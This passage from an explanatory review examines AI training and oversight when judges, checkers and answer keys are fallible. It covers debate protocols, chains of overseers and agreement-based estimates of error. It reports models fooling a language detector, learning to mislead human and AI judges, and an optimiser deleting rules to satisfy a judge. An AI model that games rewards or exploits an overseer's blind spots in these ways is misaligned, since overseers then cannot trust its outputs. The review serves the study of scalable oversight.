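Systematic false negatives did less harm, because a model can get around them only by giving a correct answer in another form. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo found a way to fool the program that detected the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though late. This doesn't work if the checker rejects every correct answer on some topic, because the model then gets no useful signal on that topic.

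### Occasional access to a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using a better evaluator could repair the damage, by alternating the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the correct checker on every second step.

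Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker accepted all of these answers, so the models learned nothing more from it, and almost all further learning came from the one step in ten that used the correct checker.

### Wrong answers the model already favours

An arbiter can also make the same errors as the model. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made of wrong answers that the same model had given to maths problems. This is the re-examination that the Bridgewater post described. They first removed the supposedly wrong answers that were right, about 16 per cent of the total.

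Trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong keys, the average drop in score across several tests grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong to 9.8 points with 100 per cent wrong.

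Rewards were about two and a half times as high with the wrong answer key as with the correct one, because the model already tended to give the wrong key's answers. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the wrong key was working better. The model's answers also became less varied, and when it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

Knowing the error rate did not solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tested a method that corrects the reward for random errors, and gave it the true error rate. When half the answers in the key were wrong, models trained with this method or four other improved algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than models given ordinary training with a correct key. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but in this test they did.

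Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They corrected the sample of database queries mentioned earlier, in which 62 per cent of the 600 examples had errors. Five larger models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. That loss is modest for an answer key with so many errors, perhaps because a wrong query in the key rewards only queries that return the same wrong result, which a model may seldom produce. A model has far more room to exploit a reviewer who accepts anything that looks professional.

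### Learning to convince the arbiter

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary training could make models better at persuading human reviewers to accept errors. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent.

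These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how quickly human reviewers would get worse at spotting errors.

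*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured a similar effect with AI judges. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and judged them without seeing the right answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process with the updated model. Zhou measured the true scores on 1,319 test problems, using an answer key that neither the model nor the judge could see.

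| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Judge's J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The first two rows average three training runs, and the other rows come from one of those runs. By the end of training, the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores were not inflated. The problem therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

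The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A larger Qwen model accepted 57 per cent of the wrong answers before the training and 77 per cent afterwards. Requiring three judges from different developers to agree did not prevent the rise, because their mistakes overlapped. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference.

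Zhou's model got only a fifth of the problems right because Zhou had told it to answer without its usual reasoning. When it could reason normally, it was right about 84 per cent of the time, and the judge's pass rate after training exceeded the true accuracy by only about 9 points. That gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so inflated approval is a greater danger on tasks the model usually fails, which are also the tasks where a developer most needs a reliable arbiter.

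Zhou also found a remedy, though it works only on problems the judge can solve. When the judge had to write down its own answer before considering the model's, it accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers. Merely telling it to recompute the result left the figure at 71.9 per cent. This judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems by itself. In a test on programming problems, the same rule made the weakest judge worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

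### Optimisation and final authority

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same process would affect AI systems doing safety research. Much of this research requires judgments that people make badly, such as whether a test on one model is evidence about another. If developers train such a system on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

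This can happen even while the work improves. Suppose an AI's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80. Training then removes nine-tenths of the errors reviewers can catch and none of the others. The total falls to 28, but reviewers now catch only 8 of them, or 29 per cent. If they still believe they catch 80 per cent, they will conclude from those 8 that they have missed about 2 errors, when they have missed 20.

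In many fields, later experiments would expose those 20 errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They add that AI mistakes may be unfamiliar to human reviewers and many copies of one model may make the same mistake.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and human researchers also write for reviewers. In the example above, total errors fell by almost three-quarters, which might be a good trade if every error were equally harmful. The argument is strongest where one missed error could be disastrous. It would be much weaker if skills learned on tasks that people can check transferred reliably to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues see that as a possible solution but consider it unproven.

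*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports similar problems with an optimiser, software that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. In one case, a fault in the import software had labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, so the error affected every later contract instead of only one.

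In another case, the optimiser added wording that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but its ability to find defects stayed the same. Wahi concludes that the danger comes from giving a fallible judge final authority over an optimiser, because the optimiser will exploit the judge's errors. He proposes treating the judge as an adviser and letting fixed, mechanical checks overrule it.

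These are field observations from test sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly from single runs. The remedy makes the labels the final authority instead of the judge, so the labels need checking too. Under Wahi's rules, a change that passes the earlier checks stays if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. Deleting the tax rules raised the agent's agreement with a wrong label, so this rule alone would have kept the deletion.

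### Systematic errors that did little harm

Not every systematic error leads to a plateau or a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming exercises from MBPP, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a larger set (about 105 per exercise). The MBPP audit mentioned earlier, in which about half of the programs that only the original tests accepted were actually wrong, comes from the same study.

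The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on what the model learned. On new exercises, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results.

These wrong programs seem to have been ordinary mistakes that the model was already making, and they did not become more common during training. All 55 programs in the largest group were different, so the model had no single trick to learn. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps. A more capable model might find a pattern they missed, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale.

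This fits the main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's survey, that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger usually reduce accuracy somewhat or do little harm. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, but found the same pattern in studies with natural errors. In one, a judge tended to accept certain stock openings, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became one of these openings.

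The evidence for this conclusion is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training.

### Students that outgrow their supervisors

A trained model can also become more accurate than the arbiter that supplied its labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) called this weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a strong student model on labels from a weaker teacher, and the student corrected some of the teacher's mistakes without seeing any true answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because the student already understands the task, so "give the right answer" can be a simpler explanation of the labels than a rule that also reproduces the teacher's scattered mistakes.

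The student avoided only some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect a model to keep mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", since learning the rule helps it match many labels at once. By the same logic, the student of the medical expert above would probably ignore the expert's scattered errors but learn the outdated dose.

Harris and colleagues propose a way to reduce such errors. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator who will give the feedback. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model will learn how its answers should vary with the evaluator and extend the pattern to one that was not part of its training.

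In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated 64.8 per cent of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without the labels. The original model had scored 82.0 per cent, so labelling prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

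In the second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check single-digit additions, using a reward that depended partly on agreeing with the user. They stated in the prompt how easily the evaluator was swayed. When they then described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 per cent without the descriptions. The result was unstable, and the method failed in three of the nine runs.

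When Harris and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the feedback, the benefit disappeared in both experiments. The method therefore needs both accurate descriptions and feedback that varies between evaluators. A developer with a single final arbiter may have neither, because it can't describe a bias it hasn't noticed, and that bias would affect every case in the same way.

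## Debate and chains of overseers with a fallible judge

Researchers designed debate for work that a person can't judge as a whole. Two models argue until their disagreement comes down to one small question, and the person answers only that. Theoretical proofs show that this can work, but they assume the person answers the small question correctly.

### The oracle model

A report's main claim might rest on ten sub-claims, each of which rests on ten smaller ones. Each of those rests on ten more that a person could check in a few minutes. The claims form a tree with 1,000 claims at the bottom, called leaves. A person who checked every leaf could work back up to a verdict on the main claim, but few people would have time to do that for every report.

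Debate follows a single path through the tree. Alice, the model that defends the main claim, says whether each of the ten sub-claims is true. Bob, the opposing model, picks an answer to dispute, and Alice breaks that sub-claim down in the same way. After three such choices they reach a leaf, and the human's answer decides who wins. If Alice's verdict on the main claim is wrong, at least one of her supporting answers must also be wrong at every level, and Bob will win if he can always find one. If all her answers are true, there is no wrong answer for him to find.

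*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the number of human answers needed can stay constant no matter how long the computation is, if the human always answers the same question the same way. If the answers vary randomly, the number needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly a shift in the human's answers can change the result. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the debate transcript a judge must inspect, and also concludes that complex tasks may need very little human judgment.

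In these models, the human's answer to a leaf question is correct by definition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) writes it as O(u), the oracle's answer to question u, and has no separate symbol for the true answer. The proof therefore still holds if the human makes mistakes, but it guarantees only the result that would follow from all the human's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

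### One wrong leaf

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on how the sub-claims combine. A 50-step proof is valid only if every step is. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a random 1 per cent of valid steps, a review of all 50 will reject a valid proof about 40 per cent of the time. In a debate, Bob chooses which step the reviewer sees, so he can defeat a valid proof if he can predict a single step that the reviewer will wrongly reject.

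Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on a topic support it. If the claimed count is 50 of 99 papers, one mistake reverses the result, but if it is 66, reversing the result takes 17 mistakes.

They measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that any set of changes that would reverse the result has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights that meets this condition.

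| Alice's argument | Changes needed to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A proof with 50 steps | 1 | 50 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |

Under their protocol, Alice loses immediately if ρ is above a fixed limit. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's overall answer is wrong, the draw hits a wrong sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, even if Bob doesn't know which sub-claims are wrong. This avoids a problem in earlier protocols, where a debater could write an argument with a flaw that an equally capable opponent couldn't find.

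Over *d* levels, one run catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time. A full tree with 99 branches at each level has 970,299 leaves. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that interacts with the human only by asking questions can do substantially better.

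The limit on ρ excludes arguments that one mistake could overturn, but each run still ends with one human verdict. Li and colleagues guarantee that an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, but only if the human never contradicts a true answer. Over 190 runs, a human who errs at random 1 per cent of the time has an 85 per cent chance of contradicting an honest Alice at least once. The protocol could tolerate random errors by allowing Alice to lose a few runs. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because a dishonest Bob can ignore the prescribed probabilities and steer towards questions that the human gets wrong. Alice could avoid these losses by predicting the human's verdicts instead of giving true answers.

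The figure of 17 mistakes can also mislead if the mistakes have a common cause. If 20 of the papers use the same faulty dataset, one misjudgment about the data could change the verdict on all 20. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may not work for AI safety research because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Letting one debater overwrite answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replaces the perfect human with one who makes a limited number of mistakes in unknown places. If questions *x* come from a distribution μ and H(x) is the human's answer, the assumption is:

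P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε

The protocol then lets Bob choose a classifier, a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions drawn from μ for rejection. Whenever a marked question reaches the human during the debate, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.

If the main claim is false, Alice can win only if the human gets some leaf wrong. But the human errs on at most a share ε of questions, so Bob can mark exactly those and correct them. If the claim is true, Bob can misuse the same power to overwrite correct answers that Alice needs. According to Irving, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if some argument for the claim would survive errors on any share ε of questions. The rule therefore rejects false claims, but it also rejects true ones whose support is too narrow to survive such errors.

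Bob can't list a decision for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, when the main question arrives. The protocol asks Cliff whether to reject each leaf question, and resets Cliff every time so that earlier questions have no influence. It also tests Cliff on questions sampled from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins. Irving is also less sure of the result for debaters with limited computing power, who could protect only against sets of errors simple enough to describe.

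### Which questions ε measures

An error rate of 1 per cent means little without a specified set of questions. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which is the leaf questions that trained debaters produce.

Suppose a reviewer errs on 1 per cent of ordinary questions, and all the mistakes involve charts with a misleading axis. Such charts appear in 2 per cent of ordinary questions, so the reviewer gets half of them wrong. If trained debaters steer 60 per cent of debates to these charts, the reviewer will be wrong in 30 per cent of debates. In the worst case, nearly all the debaters' questions could come from the small share that the reviewer gets wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe.

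Bob could still block false claims in this example by overwriting answers, because the reviewer's mistakes fit within an allowance of 1 per cent of ordinary questions. But if debates often end on rare kinds of question, Bob can also overwrite most of the correct answers that Alice relies on. Measuring ε on the induced distribution gives Bob less power over these questions, and the developers can observe that distribution in the debaters' behaviour. However, the human may be wrong about these questions far more often than about ordinary ones, and the questions may change whenever the debaters are trained further.

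### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Experiments can't verify ε if many questions have no known true answer to compare with the human's. Irving suggested that where extra effort makes answers more accurate, developers could learn something about ε by having larger and more expert teams spend longer on the same questions, though they would also need to know μ. Otherwise, he suggested raising ε until debate stopped making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly.

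Irving admitted that the second option, finding the largest ε that debate can tolerate, "isn't amazing". That ε may be smaller than the human's error rate. For example, if debate stops working when ε exceeds 2 per cent and people err on 5 per cent of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Dai's other objection was that very few claims might survive. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and debating whether one particular program does. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob really chooses the classifier after seeing the main question, which he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

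A simple example supports Dai's concern. If there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers, but he needs to change only 17 to defeat the argument from 66 of 99 papers. More claims would survive if ε applied only to the answers an argument uses. The argument from 66 papers, for example, could withstand changes to 16 of its 99 answers, or 16 per cent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a limit of this kind. It gives a method for one model to prove its answer to a checker, provided the answer would stay the same if a share ε of the human verdicts behind it were wrong. The number of human verdicts needed is then proportional to 1/ε. But the method requires the human's errors to be rare within every argument, and a model that can predict where the human errs could choose an argument where those errors are concentrated.

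Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought any single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation tends to push their mistakes in a predictable direction.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers can count a judge's errors if they use questions with known answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people to judge arguments about passages they could not read in full. The judges were wrong 16 per cent of the time after debates and 26 per cent after consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. People who judged the debates were wrong 12 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people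 who had neither the passage nor a debate.

Some of this benefit came from debaters quoting text that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had little or no effect when judges could read everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case, with AI judges that saw both the task and the proposed answer.

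A strong model, the proposer, answered one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic, using the same model, decided whether to agree with the answer, and the two then argued their positions. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended the answer without a critic. Hidden tests or the puzzle's exact solution determined whether the answer was actually correct.

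Elasky and colleagues report mistakes as shares of all cases. The table shows these shares converted to approximate error rates for wrong and right answers, with consultancy first and debate second.

| Proposer and judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | 0.35 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.78 |
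| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | 0.26 → 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% | 0.46 → 0.46 |

In the first three pairings, debate greatly reduced false positives. For the Opus judge, the effect depends on the baseline. When it was given only the answer and no arguments, it rejected about 35 per cent of right answers and accepted about 41 per cent of wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, debate almost eliminated false rejections but slightly increased false acceptances.

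Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Only five pairings were tested, so these conditions for success are still a hypothesis. In the first pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain from debate on the main measure of accuracy, and a stronger judge cut it by about three-quarters, because both changes made the judge better without a critic.

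Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended up close to the critic's, so the critic's blind spots remained. In at least 89 per cent of their wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judges adopted the proposer's rule without properly testing it. A trained model might learn to exploit this systematic error. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on the verdicts, so their results show how accurate the rewards would be but not what a model would learn from them.

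Mistakes in the answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on Python exercises, judges appeared to accept 90 per cent of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One exercise asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters gave ten, the judge agreed, and the test marked all of them wrong. An automated audit flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 exercises.

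*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate on mathematical problems, using a weak AI judge. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but accuracy levelled off below what training with verified answers achieved. The researchers still expect models trained through debate to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. They found that a debater learns to exploit a judge's blind spots more easily than it learns to convince the judge of a correct solution.

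Results with AI judges may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave about half of its judges a correct general belief and half a mistaken one before debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Only the human judges corrected their judgments through debate. The format also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work together to reduce their disagreement to points that a weak judge could check, and reports that judge accuracy improved by 12.9 per cent on average.

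### When a person makes a mistake in a check

Zhang and colleagues treat the truth as separate from the human's verdict. In their model, an AI system defends a claim and a person runs a series of checks on it. The person carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least *c*. A false claim passes a correctly executed check with a probability of at most *q*. In the worst case, every bungled check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

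1 − c × (1 − q)

These bounds multiply over several checks, and the person accepts the claim once the product is small enough. Because one failed check is enough for rejection, a true claim can fail because of a single error, and more checks create more chances for error.

Small checks can still help when the person doing them makes mistakes. Suppose someone is reviewing the product of two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication correctly would expose any mistake, but Zhang and colleagues assume a 6.2 per cent chance that the person makes an error along the way, which is above their 5 per cent limit for accepting a wrong product. The person could instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and compare the results. This check catches a wrong product only half the time, but the person does it correctly about 99 per cent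 of the time. Five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3 per cent, while a right product still passes at least 91 per cent of the time.

That advantage depends on assumed numbers. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too. Small checks can also be useless if each covers too little. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one. A person who checks requirements at random and is right 90 per cent of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of false acceptance to 5 per cent. But a perfect schedule is guaranteed only a 0.9³⁰⁰ chance of passing 300 checks, which is practically zero.

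The model makes human error explicit, but someone still has to supply a value for *c*. An average success rate isn't enough, because the bound must hold for any output from the AI system, including accurate information presented confusingly. The bound would also have to account for reviewers' tendency to favour an answer they have already seen, which Recchia and colleagues measured.

In simulations, an AI reviewer's accuracy varied widely between two sets of questions. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of right answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones without revision, giving a J of 0.52. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of right answers and 32 per cent of wrong ones, giving a J of −0.07. The true J on the second set could be zero, with the negative result due to chance, but the reviewer clearly lost most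 of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Chains of overseers

If a person can't oversee the most capable system, they might oversee a weaker one that oversees a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would work. At each step, a trusted overseer, called the Guard, plays against a stronger, untrusted system, called the Houdini, that tries to defeat it. If the Guard wins, the Houdini becomes the next trusted Guard.

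They estimated the players' strengths from four games between language models. In debate, the Guard is the judge, and the debaters are the Houdinis. The other games involve a hidden saboteur, malicious code, and an AI system trying to escape from its developers. The researchers gave each model separate Elo scores as a Guard and as a Houdini. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the difference between two scores determines the chance of winning:

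P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))

A Guard whose score equals its opponent's has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind has a 9 per cent chance. Engels and colleagues then estimated how these scores change with a model's general ability, which they measured with a separate Elo rating based on public votes. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so they multiplied the chances for each step and chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success.

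For a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the hidden saboteur, 10.0 per cent for malicious code and 9.4 per cent for the escape game. Debate's score is just above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not become better at defeating them.

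Multiplying the chances of success at each step makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. Three steps with a 90 per cent chance each give 73 per cent overall, but if the true chance is 80 per cent, the result is 51 per cent. Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could compound or reduce the errors. The games may also make a Guard's task too easy, because the Houdinis were ordinary models told to play an adversary. A real chain might use several generations of one developer's models, and Bowkis and colleagues note that shared weights and training data can make AI outputs more correlated. An overseer could then miss a flaw in its successor because both have it.

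Engels and colleagues also assume that the first Guard in the chain is trustworthy. Their formula includes the chance that it loses its game, but not the chance that it is working against its developers or enforcing a mistaken standard. If the developers were only 90 per cent sure that the first Guard was trustworthy, and the chain failed whenever it wasn't, the three-step estimate would fall from 73 to 66 per cent. A mistaken standard could be harder to notice, because every later Guard could win its game by enforcing the same mistake.

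## Estimating the final arbiter's error from agreement alone

A developer with no answer key can still measure how often the final arbiter agrees with other evaluators. Comparing it with one other evaluator isn't enough to estimate its error rate, because a disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong. With two others, the developer can calculate the accuracy of all three from their pairwise agreement rates, provided that the evaluators' errors are independent.

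### Three evaluators and no answer key

Suppose the arbiter and two other evaluators, B and C, judge the same answers without seeing one another's verdicts. Half the answers are right, and each evaluator is equally accurate on right and wrong ones. Their errors are independent: given the true answer, a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for B and C:

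agreement = (B's accuracy × C's accuracy) + (1 − B's accuracy) × (1 − C's accuracy)

This becomes simpler if we write *a* for 2 × accuracy − 1, which equals Youden's J under these assumptions. For any pair:

2 × agreement − 1 = the first evaluator's *a* × the second evaluator's *a*

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter and B | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Arbiter and C | 0.71 | 0.42 |
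| B and C | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the arbiter's two products and dividing by the third cancels B and C, which leaves the square of the arbiter's *a*:

a² = 0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.49

The arbiter's *a* is therefore 0.7, and its accuracy is 0.85. Dividing 0.56 and 0.42 by 0.7 gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, which correspond to accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80. B is more accurate than the arbiter, and a developer could not discover this by scoring B against the arbiter's verdicts.

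The square root could also be −0.7. Evaluators who are right 15, 10 and 20 per cent of the time would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume that they do better than chance. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a judge who is right 30 per cent of the time is, once its verdicts are reversed, as informative as one who is right 70 per cent of the time. But Li uses labelled cases to find out which judges to reverse.

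The estimate also needs a fair number of cases. With 200 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the arbiter's accuracy would run from roughly 0.78 to 0.92, narrowing to about 0.83 to 0.87 with 2,000.

### Dawid and Skene's estimation loop

Real evaluators are often stricter on some answers than on others, and the mix of right and wrong answers is rarely even. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general method for such cases. They considered patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each observer a separate error rate for every combination of true answer and recorded answer.

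Three yes/no evaluators can vote in eight patterns. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, so they supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each evaluator, and the share of answers that are right. The data are therefore just sufficient, and the method finds the unknowns by repetition:

1. Guess the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
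2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each evaluator's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to the evaluators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

For example, suppose the current estimates are the accuracies above, and the arbiter accepts an answer that B and C reject. The odds that the answer is right are (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.157, or a probability of about 14 per cent. In the next round, this case counts as 0.86 of an error for the arbiter and 0.14 of an error each for B and C. This procedure is known as expectation-maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure".

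This calculation gives the arbiter no special status, so its verdict can be overruled. In a review of how to estimate error rates in medicine without an error-free measure, Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, because doing so biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

Dawid and Skene's method needs many shared cases when the scores have several levels. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 25 error rates for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared it with plain averaging on news summaries scored by five AI judges. On all 1,600 summaries, its scores correlated at 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for the average. On samples of 50, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method uses only five numbers to describe each judge and reached a correlation of 0.550 on the small samples.

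### Two evaluators and two populations

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate error rates with only two evaluators. It considered a new medical test that doctors could compare only with an older test of unknown accuracy. If doctors give both tests to people from two populations, one with a higher rate of the disease than the other, and the tests' errors are independent given the true diagnosis, the results are enough to estimate both tests' error rates and the disease's frequency in each population.

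The same idea could work for an arbiter and a model judge who both review the output of a weak model and a strong one. Suppose the weak model is right 30 per cent of the time and the strong one 80 per cent, though the developer knows neither figure. With the accuracies above, the arbiter accepts 36 per cent of the weak model's answers and 71 per cent of the strong model's, a rise of 35 points. The model judge accepts 34 and 74 per cent, a rise of 40 points. The two rises are in the same ratio as the reviewers' J values, 0.7 to 0.8. The developer can then work out the remaining unknowns from how often both reviewers accept the same answer.

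This works only if each evaluator has the same error rates on both models' answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it evaluates, so developers can't generally carry them over from one AI agent to another. If the strong model's mistakes are subtler and the arbiter accepts 40 per cent of them instead of 15, its acceptance rate for that model is 76 per cent instead of 71. The arbiter's acceptance rate is then 40 points higher for the strong model than for the weaker one, the same difference as B's. By this comparison the arbiter looks as accurate as B, because it accepts more of the strong model's mistakes.

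### When evaluators share errors

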